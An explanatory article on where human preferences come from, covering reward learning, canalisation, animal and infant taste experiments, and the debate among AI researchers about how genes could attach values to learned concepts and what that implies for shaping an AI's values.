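# Innate and learned preferences: where human wants come from, and how much of them an AI would have to learn

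## What does it mean to call a preference innate or learned?

A preference is a lasting tendency to choose, seek or like one thing over another. People prefer sweet drinks to bitter ones and company to isolation, and most prefer a banknote to a blank slip of the same paper. Genes contribute fairly directly to some preferences. Others, such as the liking for banknotes, come from living among people who accept banknotes, and a few appear almost everywhere although neither genes nor teachers seem to specify them. Biologists and psychologists have disagreed about where to draw the lines between these kinds of preference at least since Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace differed over whether birds build their nests by instinct. The disagreement now also matters to researchers who want artificial intelligence to share or serve human values, meaning what people want for its own sake, including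 what they would endorse on reflection.

Two terms from the study of reward help distinguish innate preferences from learned ones. A primary reward is a signal, produced by genetically specified circuits, that makes an event good or bad without prior learning. The standard example is the response to sugar on the tongue. Learned value is the worth a thing acquires because experience has linked it to reward. *PVLV*, a model of the brain's reward signals by O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues, assigns the two to separate systems, one that operates while a primary reward is arriving and one that learns about the cues that come before it.

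### How a picture of a carton acquires value

Ivan Pavlov's dogs heard a bell and then got meat powder, and after enough repetitions they salivated at the bell alone. Daw and Tobler (2014), in *Value Learning through Reinforcement*, explain the standard account of such learning, which rests on a comparison between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. In symbols:

V ← V + α(r − V)

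Here V is the reward the learner currently predicts from a cue, and r is the reward it then receives. The difference r − V is the prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the prediction.

Suppose an adult shows a child a picture of an unfamiliar juice carton and then gives the child a sip of the juice. Let the sip count as r = 1, the picture's starting value be 0, and α be 0.5.

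| Sip | V before | Prediction error (r − V) | V after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

The picture gains a lot of value from the first sip and little from the fourth, because by then the juice is hardly a surprise. If the adult shows the picture a fifth time and brings no juice, r is 0, the error is −0.9375, and V drops to about 0.47. For a slower learner with α = 0.1, V would have reached only 0.34 after the same four sips, but it would also drop less when the juice didn't come. V is in effect a running average of past rewards, weighted toward the most recent. If juice comes half the time, V ends up fluctuating around 0.5.

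Dopamine neurons, a small group of widely connected cells in the midbrain, signal something close to this error. They fire in bursts when an animal gets a reward it did not expect. In one experiment that Daw and Tobler describe, monkeys saw five pictures that were followed by a drink with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. The higher the probability, the weaker the burst when the drink came. When an expected drink did not come, the cells' firing briefly fell below its resting rate. If the cells signaled only the reward itself, the bursts would have been the same size every time.

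A cue can also gain value from another cue. A dog that already salivates to a bell can learn to salivate to a click that precedes the bell, even if the click has never been paired with food. The simple rule can't explain this, because no food arrives on those trials and the error should be negative. Daw and Tobler therefore turn to an extension called temporal difference learning, in which the value a cue has already acquired can be used to learn the value of an earlier cue. A chain of this sort might lead from valuing food to valuing coins.

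The formula doesn't explain where r comes from. It shows how the picture gained value for a child who likes juice, but not why the child likes juice. Some of the juice's value may come from earlier learning, but that learning also needed an r, so the chain has to begin with something that was good or bad without any learning. "Learned" therefore has a fairly exact meaning in this area of psychology, and it presupposes something unlearned.

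### Three senses of "innate"

"Innate" is even less clearly defined than "learned". The biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings of the word in 1991, and fifteen years later he and the philosopher Matteo Mameli collected twenty-six candidate definitions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). Arguments about preferences mostly use three of the meanings: present at birth, not acquired by learning, and canalised (developing in much the same way across a range of environments). Below, "innate" means not acquired by learning unless otherwise specified.

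Development is "canalised" when it reaches the same result across a wide range of conditions, an idea the developmental geneticist Waddington (1942) used in *Canalization of Development and the Inheritance of Acquired Characters*. Waddington later wrote in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* that natural selection tends to make bodies turn out more or less normal even when the genes or the surroundings are slightly off. Waddington pictured this as a ball rolling down a hillside cut by valleys. A knock may push the ball up the side of its valley, but it rolls back, and a deeper valley can bring it back from a harder knock.

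A preference can be unlearned yet absent at birth. Adult sexual desire arrives a decade or more after birth, and nobody has to teach an adolescent to have it, whatever part experience plays in what they desire. A preference can also be present at birth but learned, because learning can begin in the womb. A human fetus can hear its mother's voice in the last months of pregnancy, so a newborn who prefers that voice may well have learned to. Birds allow a cleaner test, because experimenters can play chosen sounds to an egg. *Prenatal auditory learning in avian vocal learners and non-learners* measured the heart rates of embryos from several bird families, including penguins, while repeatedly playing them calls of their own species. In every species tested, the embryos' response faded with repetition, which is habituation, a very simple kind of learning.

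A trait can also be both canalised and learned. The philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out that everyone believes water quenches thirst. Any environment in which a human can survive will produce that belief, so it develops about as reliably as any trait can, yet people presumably learn it by drinking. Universality is therefore at best a clue that a trait is unlearned.

Another difficulty with canalisation is that a trait can resist one influence and give way to another. The philosophers Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery illustrate this with two American songbirds. Other males' songs have little effect on how a male cowbird's song develops but a large effect on a male song sparrow's, so the cowbird's song is more canalised against that influence. But female cowbirds shape the males' song through their behaviour in courtship, and against that influence the cowbird's song is less canalised than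 the song sparrow's. Calling a preference canalised therefore means little without specifying which differences in environment it withstands.

Having several senses of "innate" would do little harm if people kept them separate, but there is some evidence that they don't. Griffiths and colleagues gave members of the public descriptions of birdsong that varied in whether the song resisted environmental influence, whether the whole species shared it, and whether it served a purpose. Either of the first two features alone was enough to make people call the song innate, and purpose had a weaker effect in the same direction. Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels put the questions to scientists, who answered much as the public had. The sample was small and the questions covered only birdsong, but the result fits a long record of researchers showing that a trait is innate in one sense and then drawing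 conclusions that require another.

### Ducklings that listened to themselves

Ducklings' preference for their own species' call is the best-known case of a preference that looked innate and turned out to be more complicated. A mallard hen leads her newly hatched brood from the nest with an assembly call, and ducklings go to it even if they hatched in an incubator and have never heard a hen. Given a choice between a loudspeaker playing the mallard's call and one playing the wood duck's, ducklings of each species go to their own. This is both a newborn test and a deprivation experiment, and most observers would have concluded from it that the preference is innate.

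The psychologist Gottlieb (1991), in *Experiential Canalization of Behavioral Development*, summarises experiments on why ducklings prefer the maternal call of their own species. Mallards were attracted by the call's tempo, about four notes a second, and wood ducks by a falling pitch at around 1,200 hertz. Ducklings begin to vocalise while they are still in the egg. Their peeping sounds nothing like a hen to a human listener, but it contains the same features in an abstract form. So Gottlieb prevented some embryos from hearing themselves or their siblings, partly by muting them. After hatching, the mallards among them were still drawn to maternal calls, but they responded to those of other species as readily as to the mallard's.

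Peeping had no effect if a duckling heard it only after hatching. It also had to be the kind of peeping that embryos make, because a duckling's voice changes after hatching and loses the necessary features.

In earlier work, Gottlieb had trained muted mallards to favour a chicken's call or a wood duck's, but had tested those two calls only against each other. Gottlieb admits having doubted that any training could make mallards prefer another species' call to the mallard's own, and tested this in a companion study published in the same year. Mallards that had not heard the embryonic contact call could come to prefer another species' maternal call, but exposure to the contact call prevented this. The contact call therefore made the ducklings responsive to their own species' maternal call and also kept them from learning to prefer another's.

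Under natural conditions, nearly every duckling develops the preference, because nearly every duckling peeps in the egg and has siblings that do the same. The preference is present at hatching and canalised, but it depends on a particular experience at a particular time. Gottlieb concluded that ordinary experience can form one of the walls of Waddington's valley, whereas Waddington had credited those walls to genes. He also complained that the landscape is only a metaphor and doesn't explain how the buffering happens. Turkheimer and Gottesman (1991), in *Individual Differences and the Canalization of Human Behavior*, conceded that some psychologists had oversimplified, but answered that the field had long since dealt with the complexities of how genes and environments act together.

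More recent work with mallards shows how intertwined the innate and the learned can be. Imprinting is the process by which a young bird comes to follow a parent. In *Imprinting on time-structured acoustic stimuli in ducklings*, Monteiro, Hart and Kacelnik (2021) describe this process as canalised, but say that what the bird follows depends on what it meets as a newborn. They compared day-old ducklings' readiness to imprint on sounds made from mallard calls and on white noise, and interpret the results as consistent with a strong innate preference for natural sounds. They may be right, but a day-old duckling has normally been hearing its own calls since before it hatched. On Gottlieb's evidence, "innate" can therefore safely mean only that the ducklings didn't need to hear a hen to develop the preference.

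### Lehrman's objection and the replies

In 1953, the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman made the general case against the word "innate". He was criticizing Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen called a behaviour innate if, among other things, it appeared in animals raised in isolation. Lehrman replied that isolation removes only some of an animal's experiences. A chick pecks soon after hatching without being taught, but Zing-Yang Kuo had traced the movements of pecking back to movements the embryo makes in the egg. Calling a behaviour innate seems to explain it, so people stop investigating how it develops. Someone who calls pecking innate, for example, has no reason to study the embryo.

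Later findings support this argument. Gottlieb cites an experiment by Josh Wallman in which chicks could not see their own toes for the first two days after hatching. When offered mealworms, which chicks normally eat readily, these chicks stared at them. A researcher would probably not think to control for the sight of a chick's own toes, and if influences of this kind are common, many traits count as innate only because nobody has thought of the right experience to remove. Tinbergen came to accept the argument. By 1963 he regarded the term "innate" as "heuristically harmful" and held that a deprivation experiment can show only that the factor removed was not needed.

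Lorenz kept the distinction but redefined it in 1965. People develop calluses where their skin rubs, so the fit between callus and pressure point comes from the individual's own history. Ostriches, however, hatch with calluses where their legs will press on the ground, and Lorenz attributed that fit to natural selection acting on their ancestors. On this view, a trait is innate to the extent that its fit with the world comes from inherited information, however much experience it needs to develop.

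Gottlieb's muted ducklings show that a mallard needs experience to develop a preference that matches the mallard hen's call. The ducklings got the tempo from their own peeping as embryos, not from the hen. Mallards inherit that peep, and its resemblance to their mothers' call is presumably not a coincidence. The experiments therefore refute the idea that the preference develops without experience, but they don't refute Lorenz's later claim.

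A transplant experiment supports the reply more directly. *When sounds come alive* reports that researchers replaced parts of the developing nervous system in chicken embryos with the same tissue from quail embryos, and the chicks that hatched came to prefer quail calls. The transplanted tissue may have needed experience to produce this preference, but the difference between these chicks and ordinary ones began with the tissue.

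*Conceived This Way*, by Northcott and Piccinini, proposes that a trait is innate to the degree that factors inside the organism at its origin cause it, and acquired to the degree that outside factors do. This definition usefully makes innateness a matter of degree. But it also seems to imply that a mallard whose preference was shaped by hearing its own peeping has a more innate preference than one that heard its siblings' peeping instead, which is odd, because both birds want the same thing for nearly the same reason.

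Some philosophers and biologists would rather drop the word "innate". Bateson's advice was to "say what you mean", even if it takes a longer sentence, and that is good advice for particular cases. Lehrman was right that "innate" explains nothing by itself, and anyone who uses it still has to explain how the preference develops. But the word does refer to a real difference. A quail and a chicken hatched in identical incubators can want different things, and the incubators can't explain why.

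### What the evidence can show

Researchers rely mainly on four kinds of evidence to work out where a human preference comes from, and each has its own blind spot.

- Tests on newborns can show that a preference needs no experience after birth, but they cannot exclude learning in the womb, and they miss whatever matures later.
- Deprivation experiments can show that a particular experience is unnecessary, but never that experience in general is, and ethics rules out most of them for children.
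- Comparisons between cultures can show that a preference shifts with upbringing or survives large differences in it, but a preference found everywhere may still come from experiences that every culture provides, like the belief about water.
- Twin studies, which compare identical with fraternal twins, can estimate heritability, the share of the differences among people in a population that goes with genetic differences, but they give no information about what everyone has in common, so that having one head, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, falls outside their reach.

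The question matters for AI because a child who learns what the carton means already likes sweetness, while an artificial learner running the same update rule has no r until its designers or its training supply one. If a large part of what people value rests on primary rewards, a machine could learn a great deal about human wants and still lack the rewards that gave rise to them. If most of what people value comes from experience, the right experience might be enough for a machine to come to value the same things.

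## Which preferences are present before any relevant experience?

Researchers can test a baby's reactions to taste within hours of birth, and newborns like sweetness. *First Bites* (Borowitz, 2021), a review of infant feeding, describes a study in which newborns could drink water or a sucrose solution for five minutes and took nearly three times as much of the sucrose. *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy* notes that newborns also tend to smack their lips and stick out their tongues at sucrose, while bitter solutions make them gape and wrinkle their foreheads. The difference in expressions between sucrose and water is small, since infants up to six months show only 3 to 5 percent more of these pleased expressions for sucrose. Sucrose also reduces pain, apparently by activating the brain's own opioids, so doctors and nurses give it to babies before immunisations.

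Newborns react less clearly to sour and salty tastes. They purse their lips at sour solutions, but *The Influence of Taste Liking* reports that they drink as much water with citric acid as plain water. Their facial expressions suggest that they are indifferent to water saltier than the sea. This may be because the machinery for tasting salt matures after birth, as animal studies in *Infants' and Children's Salt Taste Perception and Liking* suggest. *The Development and Public Health Implications of Food Preferences in Children* (Beckerman, Alike and colleagues, 2017) nevertheless lists salt among infants' innate preferences. That could still be correct if "innate" means unlearned rather than present at birth.

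Newborns have already tasted amniotic fluid, which a fetus starts to swallow at around twelve weeks. Borowitz reports that a fetus swallows more often when the fluid is sweet and less often when it is bitter. It's hard to rule out completely that the fetus learns this preference in the womb. But the placenta feeds the fetus, so it isn't obvious what could teach it that sweet fluid is worth swallowing.

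### From the tongue to the amygdala

Nerves carry taste signals from the tongue to the nucleus of the solitary tract, a cluster of cells in the brainstem. In humans and other primates, the signals then go to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and on to the insula, the fold of cortex that receives them first. *Sugars, Sweet Taste Receptors, and Brain Responses* explains that in rodents the signals make an extra stop in the brainstem, and that a separate branch runs from there to the hypothalamus and to the amygdala, a structure that helps give sensations their emotional value.

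Animals without a working forebrain still accept sweet things and reject bitter ones, so the brainstem alone can produce the basic reactions. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes counts the brainstem as part of a "Steering Subsystem", the mostly hardwired parts of the brain that issue rewards and reflexes. It was less clear whether the cortex also has innate likes and dislikes. Peng, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Sweet and bitter taste in the brain of awake behaving animals*, tested this in mice, whose insula has one field that responds to sweet tastes and another, about two millimetres away, that responds to bitter ones. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into the cells of one field or the other, so that a laser could make those cells fire.

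In one test, a mouse could move freely between two chambers, and the laser came on in only one. Mice with the protein in the sweet field came to prefer the laser chamber, and mice with the protein in the bitter field came to avoid it. When the researchers moved the laser to the other chamber, the preferences reversed.

Another test used plain water. Thirsty mice stopped drinking when the laser stimulated the bitter field, and some gagged and tried to clean a nonexistent taste from their mouths. Mice that were not very thirsty kept licking when each lick triggered laser stimulation of the sweet field.

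Peng and colleagues then repeated the licking test with mice that lacked a gene needed for tasting sweet and bitter. The mice had never tasted either, yet stimulating the sweet field still made them drink more and stimulating the bitter field made them drink less. This is a much stricter deprivation experiment than raising an animal on bland food, because signals from sweet or bitter tastes could never have reached the brain.

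*The Insula and Taste Learning* raises two difficulties. One is that the laser may have activated neighbouring cells that deal with pleasure or signals from the gut rather than taste. Peng and colleagues have a partial answer. They trained mice to lick when they tasted something bitter or slightly salty, and to hold back when they tasted something sweet. Mice like slightly salty water, so they could not solve the task by sorting pleasant tastes from unpleasant ones. When the laser stimulated the sweet field while a mouse was tasting the salty water, the mouse held back, as it had learned to do for sugar, which suggests that it sensed sweetness in particular.

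Mice that can't taste sweetness still come to prefer sucrose to water, apparently because their bodies detect the calories. The laser result still holds, but sugar is rewarding in at least two ways, through its taste and again after swallowing. The child in the earlier example who learned to value a juice carton probably learned from both.

Later work separated recognising a taste from liking or disliking it. In mice, the sweet field connects to one part of the amygdala and the bitter field to another. *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger* reports that mice drank more water when Wang and colleagues stimulated the sweet connection and less when they stimulated the bitter one. According to the Kavli Foundation's *No More Sweet Tooth*, the researchers could also manipulate the amygdala so that a mouse no longer liked sugar but could still identify it. Wang compared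 this to eating a favourite chocolate cake without enjoying it.

### Salt and the needs of the body

The value of sweetness changes fairly little from day to day, but how good salt tastes depends heavily on how much sodium the body has. Robinson and Berridge (2013) used this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* to test whether an animal can want something it has only ever found disgusting.

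Researchers fitted twelve rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound, and then the rat got a squirt of 9 percent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A different lever came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third was followed by neither. The rats soon nibbled at the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

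After at least fifty such pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together imitate severe sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers again, without any liquid. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled the salt lever the first time it appeared, although they had not yet tasted the salt in their new condition. They treated the sugar lever much as before and showed no new interest in the lever that predicted nothing.

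The learning rule from the juice example can't explain this. After fifty unpleasant squirts, V, the learned value of the salt lever, should have been well below zero, and the rats got no new squirts before the test that could have raised it. They should therefore have backed away. They also couldn't have been remembering an earlier time when salt had helped them, because laboratory food contains plenty of sodium and this was their first deficiency.

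What the rats did remember was that the lever meant saltiness. Robinson and Berridge propose that the brain combined this memory with the body's current state at the moment the lever appeared. They use a model from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. If one leaves out rewards further in the future, it comes to:

pull of the cue = V + log κ

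κ stands for the body's current state. When the state is the same as in training, κ is 1, log κ is 0, and the cue is as attractive or repellent as the animal has learned. Suppose, for illustration, that the learned value V is −1 and sodium deficiency raises κ to 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, and adding that to V makes the cue attractive, at about +2, without any new learning. The experiment suggests that κ has to be specific to salt, since the deficiency did not make the sugar lever more attractive.

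When the rats got the salt solution again, they also showed about forty times as many signs of enjoyment as on any earlier day. After their sodium returned to normal, the lever attracted them much less, even though they had not tasted the 9 percent solution since. A separate experiment in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found a similar reversal in dopamine neurons. When rats with normal sodium tasted salt, the cells' activity fell below its resting level. In sodium-deprived rats, it rose more than it had for sugar. The r in the learning rule therefore depends on the state of the animal's body as well as on the food.

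This flexibility has limits. In other experiments, rats in their first sodium deficiency did not choose actions that would get them salt until they had tasted it again. They seem to have judged those actions by how salt had tasted before. A new bodily need can apparently make a familiar cue attractive before the animal learns that its goal is now worth pursuing.

The rats had to learn what the lever predicted, but they did not have to learn to like saltiness when their sodium was low. That preference was already present, though it had never shown in their behaviour. An observer who had recorded every choice they made up to that day would reasonably have concluded that they hated the lever.

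### Does a sweeter diet create a sweet tooth?

Several health agencies advise people to eat fewer sweet foods, partly because they expect this to reduce the taste for sweetness. *The Sweet Tooth Trial* (Čad, Mars and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 180 Dutch adults. For six months, the researchers supplied about half of each person's food and drink and varied how much of it was sweet. The sweetness came from sugar, sweeteners, fruit and dairy products. Participants thought the study was about the colour, taste and texture of food, and only 17 guessed its purpose.

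| Group | Share of supplied items that were sweet | Planned share of energy from sweet food | Share participants reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 10–15% | 14.3% |
| Regular | 35% | 25–30% | 20.7% |
| High | 80% | 40–45% | 27.0% |

Participants rated lemonade, custard and cake, each at five levels of sweetness, before, during and after the six months. The three diets made no detectable difference to how much people liked any level. Liking for the least sweet samples rose slightly in all three groups. After the supplied food stopped, the groups gradually returned to getting about 20 percent of their energy from sweet food. Čad had expected preferences to shift, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Preference for sweet cannot be easily unlearned* (2025).

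The group assigned to the "high" diet was supposed to eat a very sweet diet but ended up eating a roughly average one. The university's project page, *Sweet tooth*, gives the Dutch average as 28 percent. Čad and colleagues take this as a sign that people seek a certain amount of sweetness and resist going far beyond it. They may be right, but the trial provides little evidence about the effects of a very sweet diet. It is better evidence that eating roughly a third less sweet food than usual doesn't reduce people's liking for sweetness.

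The funding has drawn more criticism. The Dutch government paid for part of the trial, as did the American Beverage Association, the International Sweeteners Association, Cargill, Unilever and other companies, and some of the researchers have also received money from the food industry. In *Industry-influenced study of the week*, the nutrition researcher Marion Nestle (2025) argues that eating less is bad for business and that this is why the study exists. The university replies that the companies could only give non-binding advice, that an independent committee had to approve the protocol and publications, and that the researchers registered their analyses in advance.

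These safeguards make it less likely that the companies distorted the result, though they don't remove the companies' influence over which questions get studied. Nestle mainly objects to the advice people might draw from the trial. She points out that sugar is worth avoiding for other reasons, and the university also says that the results don't make sugary food healthy. Neither point gives much reason to doubt the taste ratings, which mostly agree with other trials. Wise and colleagues had people eat less sugar for three months and found that sweet foods came to taste sweeter, but no more or less pleasant. Two trials did find changes in liking, but only for test drinks or solutions very similar to those the participants had been given or had given up.

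Even a perfect trial in adults could not show what happens in infancy, when a preference might still be adjustable. The evidence from infancy is thinner and mixed. In the newborn study that Borowitz describes, researchers retested most of the babies at six months. Those whose parents had given them sweetened water drank more sucrose than the others, but the parents had chosen what to feed them, so the families may have differed in other ways. *Sowing the Seeds of Taste* compared children who had started on sweet solid foods with those who had started on neutral ones, and found no difference between the two groups in the tastes of their diets from age one to three.

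*Dietary sugar exposure in early life* compared adults who had been in the womb or in infancy during British sugar rationing, which ended in the 1950s, with adults who had not. As adults, the groups ate about the same amount of sugar. Their average liking for sweet foods ranged only from 5.82 to 6.04 on a nine-point scale, and just one comparison between groups was statistically significant. If early exposure to sugar creates a lasting taste for sweetness, the effect is probably small.

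### Flavours that babies learn to like

Most of what people call the taste of a food is smell, and learning can shape preferences for smells much more than preferences for basic tastes. Flavours from a mother's meals get into her amniotic fluid and later into her milk. In one experiment that Beckerman and colleagues describe, researchers randomly assigned women to drink carrot juice or water during the last three months of pregnancy or while breastfeeding. At five to eight months old, babies whose mothers had drunk the carrot juice showed less dislike of carrot-flavoured cereal.

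Such effects can last for years. Borowitz reports that researchers asked Irish women late in pregnancy either to eat garlic four times a week or to avoid it. Eight years later, the children of the garlic eaters ate twice as much garlicky potato gratin as the other children. But in another experiment, nursing mothers ate caraway-flavoured hummus ten times, with no effect on whether their babies accepted caraway.

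Learning to accept bitter tastes means overcoming an unlearned dislike. Some babies need an extremely bitter formula made from broken-down milk protein. Most infants under four months drink it readily, but after six months those who have never had it refuse it. Children who had it as babies are also more willing at age five to eat sour and bitter foods. The early months may therefore be a critical period, a limited stage of life in which a particular thing can be learned, or at least a time when it is much easier to learn.

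Older babies can still learn to accept a food they dislike. In one study, mothers offered their seven-month-olds a disliked vegetable one day and a favourite food the next, and kept alternating. By the eighth offering of the disliked vegetable, the babies ate as much of it as of the favourite.

This need not mean that bitterness had become pleasant. A baby could learn that a particular vegetable is familiar and filling, and that learned value could outweigh a lasting dislike of the taste. An experiment with newborn rats fits this explanation. In *Maternal Odor Exposure Modulates Acceptance of a Bitter Taste* (Ifrán, Suárez and colleagues, 2018), pups drank more quinine when they could smell lemon, an odour they had encountered shortly after birth, even though the quinine was just as bitter. Learning can also create dislikes, as when people fall ill after a meal and can no longer stand a food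 they used to like.

### Harlow's monkeys

In the first half of the twentieth century, the standard explanation for why infants love their mothers, held by many behaviourists and psychoanalysts, was that mothers feed them. On this theory the mother is a cue, much like the picture of the juice carton, and the baby values her because of the milk.

The American psychologist Harry Harlow tested the theory on infant rhesus monkeys and reported the results in *The Nature of Love* (1958). He had noticed that monkeys raised without their mothers clung to the cloth pads on their cage floors and became upset when someone took the pads away. So he built two kinds of artificial mother, one of bare wire mesh and one covered in soft cloth, and gave each infant access to both. For half the infants only the wire figure provided milk, and for the other half only the cloth figure did.

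Both groups spent most of their time clinging to the cloth figure. The monkeys fed by the wire figure went to it to drink and then returned to the cloth, and their preference for the cloth grew stronger as they got older. If they had learned attachment from feeding, each meal should have made the wire figure more attractive to them, and the cloth figure should have had little appeal.

Harlow's experiment refuted the feeding theory, at least for rhesus monkeys, and suggests that soft contact is a primary reward. Harlow had separated the monkeys from their mothers within hours of birth, so they had had little time to learn to like contact. But attachment also involved some learning, because the infants had to find out which figure was soft, and an infant that clings to one particular figure must have learned to recognise it.

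The monkeys needed more than soft contact, however. Harlow and his colleagues later found that monkeys raised with a cloth figure and no living companions grew up with severe social problems. Many could not mate normally, and some of the females that became mothers ignored or attacked their infants.

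## How can genes attach a preference to something the brain has yet to learn?

Genes largely determine the routes of the nerves that respond to sugar on the tongue and cloth against the skin, so we can imagine how a gene could make either sensation pleasant. But people also want their colleagues to respect them, and no nerve carries a signal for "colleague" or "respect". A child has to learn both ideas, and the brain cells that end up representing them probably differ from person to person. If any part of the wish for respect is innate, something must connect a hardwired reaction to a concept that did not exist in the brain when the wiring formed. How that connection could be made is one form of what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the "symbol grounding problem", the general question of how symbols in a mind come to be about things in the world.

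### Turner's argument

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that genes cannot directly attach a preference to something the brain has yet to learn. He began with a similar problem in AI. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees for their own sake. The AI will probably learn a concept of "tree" during training, so they might write a program that checks how many trees the AI believes there are and rewards it for a higher number. But they would have to write the program before training, when nobody can say which parts of the network will represent trees, or how.

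Turner thinks the same obstacle applies to genes:

1. Concepts probably form in the cortex, and the cortex probably starts out with random connections.
2. Which cells come to represent a concept such as "death" therefore depends on each person's history. Even the general area that handles language varies between people.
3. Genes can't wire a circuit to cells whose position is unpredictable, so they can't build one that fires when a person thinks about death and stays silent otherwise.
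4. Without such a circuit, genes can't directly make the thought of death frightening.

The same argument applies to thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, or who has higher status. Turner concluded that genes cannot hardcode a large share of human values and biases.

Turner's claim depends on what "directly" means. He accepts that genes help to shape the whole adult brain, much as a programmer shapes a network by choosing how to train it. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, complained that what one person calls a roundabout method another might call direct specification. Turner later said that he would call a bias directly specified only if genes lay down circuitry that will fire in the relevant situations and influence the decision. A bias doesn't count if it emerges from a learning procedure and rewards that genes provide. His claim therefore rules out only one mechanism for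 an innate fear or desire, and leaves open whether people reliably end up with that fear or desire.

Turner also accepts that genes could do a lot with raw sensory signals. The cells that carry signals out of the eye sit in predictable places, so genes could connect them to a simple detector for cute faces and connect that detector to reward.

He drew a three-way choice from the argument, of which at least one option has to be true:

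- Evolution has found a way around the obstacle, and engineers could use it in AI.
- Evolution has found a way around it that engineers cannot copy.
- Genes cannot directly address most of the concepts that matter to people.

Turner favours the last of these. He finds it encouraging for AI, because most people come to care about their families and friends. If genes bring that about without locating any concepts, engineers might be able to shape an AI's values without locating its concepts either.

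One possible objection is that concepts form at predictable distances from each other. Every brain might learn to detect edges first, then shapes, then people, at regular intervals. Turner answers with the case of people born blind, whose brains develop a very different layout. In their brains, a circuit wired to the spot where sighted people represent other people would respond to something else. People born blind should then lack whatever concern for others the circuit normally produces, but they don't. A commenter replied that a different layout need not move the concept of a person. That is a fair point, but the case is still good evidence that caring about people doesn't depend on a fixed spot in the visual system.

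Turner first put the chance that he is wrong, and that genes can reach such concepts, at under 4 percent, then raised it to 8 percent after talking to Ngo. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3 percent, partly because of Lehrman's objection to calling pecking innate. In October 2024 he raised it to 30 percent because of gradient routing, a way of training a neural network so that what it learns from chosen examples is stored in a chosen part of the network. Lehrman's objection seems a weak reason to change the estimate, since it concerns what the word "innate" explains and not what genes can reach. Gradient routing is a stronger reason, because if something similar happens in the cortex, concepts could be learned from experience and still form in roughly predictable places. Turner says it isn't clear whether this happens.

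### Bodies, proxies and natural selection

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied that genes controlled behaviour long before any animal had a cortex. Organisms without neurons find food and avoid danger. On his account, evolution connected the newer learning tissue to these older control systems, mostly through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. Genes can fix "not hungry" as a goal, and the animal then learns which things are food. Similarly, recognising a lion sets off a chemical response in the body, and the cortex receives the resulting sensation along with the sight of the lion.

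The salt-starved rats fit this account well. Sodium deficiency made saltiness attractive, and the rats had already learned that the lever meant salt, so their genes did not need a detector for metal levers. The lion is harder to explain, because something has to set off the chemical response the first time, before the animal has learned what a lion is, and Kulveit's account doesn't specify what. Being cheated is harder still, because it has no obvious bodily state of its own. Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older circuitry, but asked how anyone knew that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

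Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI, proposed a more specific mechanism, which he calls proxy matching. Genes build a crude detector that tends to fire at the same time as the learned circuit the preference must attach to. The detector only has to pick out that circuit early in learning, and the learned circuit can then take over. Cannell's main example is a chick following its mother. The chick's innate detector may respond to little more than large, moving things that stay nearby, but in a normal nest those are almost always its parents.

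This idea is attractive partly because it predicts particular mistakes. A chick that hatches among people should follow a person, and some do. Cannell also suggests that people get angry at inanimate objects because the proxy for a wrongdoer is crude. The idea is less convincing for jealousy. Cannell lists eye contact, smiles, tone of voice and several other possible cues, but gives no evidence about which of them matter. Turner objects that every clear case of imprinting starts from something the animal can see or hear, a kind of case he had always allowed. He tried to think of a plausible proxy for "someone is cheating me" and couldn't.

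The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller rejected the framing of the problem in *The heritability of human values* (2022), a critique of the theory of values that Turner and Quintin Pope built on this argument. He wrote that a genome never needs to "scan" a brain. Gene variants build slightly different animals, and the variants that work better spread. If the lack of a scanner were an obstacle, Miller argued, evolution could not have produced a spine, a heart or a retina either. He thinks our inability to imagine how genes would build a fear of death proves little, since nobody can follow every step by which they build a finger.

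Pope answered that the argument limits which mechanisms are available, just as chemistry limits how a cell can work without implying that cells don't work. This seems right. Natural selection explains why a useful mechanism spreads, but the mechanism still has to develop in each animal. A retina forms in the same place in nearly everyone, but where a concept forms in the brain may depend on what the person has learned. Turner added that missing adaptations are harder to see than successful ones. Suppose frogs learn to recognise a dangerous current that their senses can't detect directly. Evolution might never make them fear it, and a biologist studying the dangers frogs do avoid would probably not notice the missing fear.

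Miller's list of things that genes can build also includes antibodies. Genes provide a process that generates huge numbers of antibody variants and multiplies the ones that bind to an invading germ, so they don't need a separate design for every possible germ. Something similar could work for concepts. Turner assumes in step 3 of the argument that genes must find a concept by its position, but a connection could also form with whichever cells are active when something recognisable happens.

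### Why the brain processes each sense twice

Steven Byrnes's answer starts by dividing the brain into parts that learn their content during life and parts that don't. He sets this out in *Two subsystems*, an instalment of his series on brain-like AI that he last revised in January 2026. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 percent of the brain by volume. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains fixed rules, such as getting goosebumps in the cold or making food more rewarding when the body is undernourished, and it sends the rewards and other signals that train the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes thinks these signals largely explain why a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek status, although their cortexes learn in broadly similar ways.

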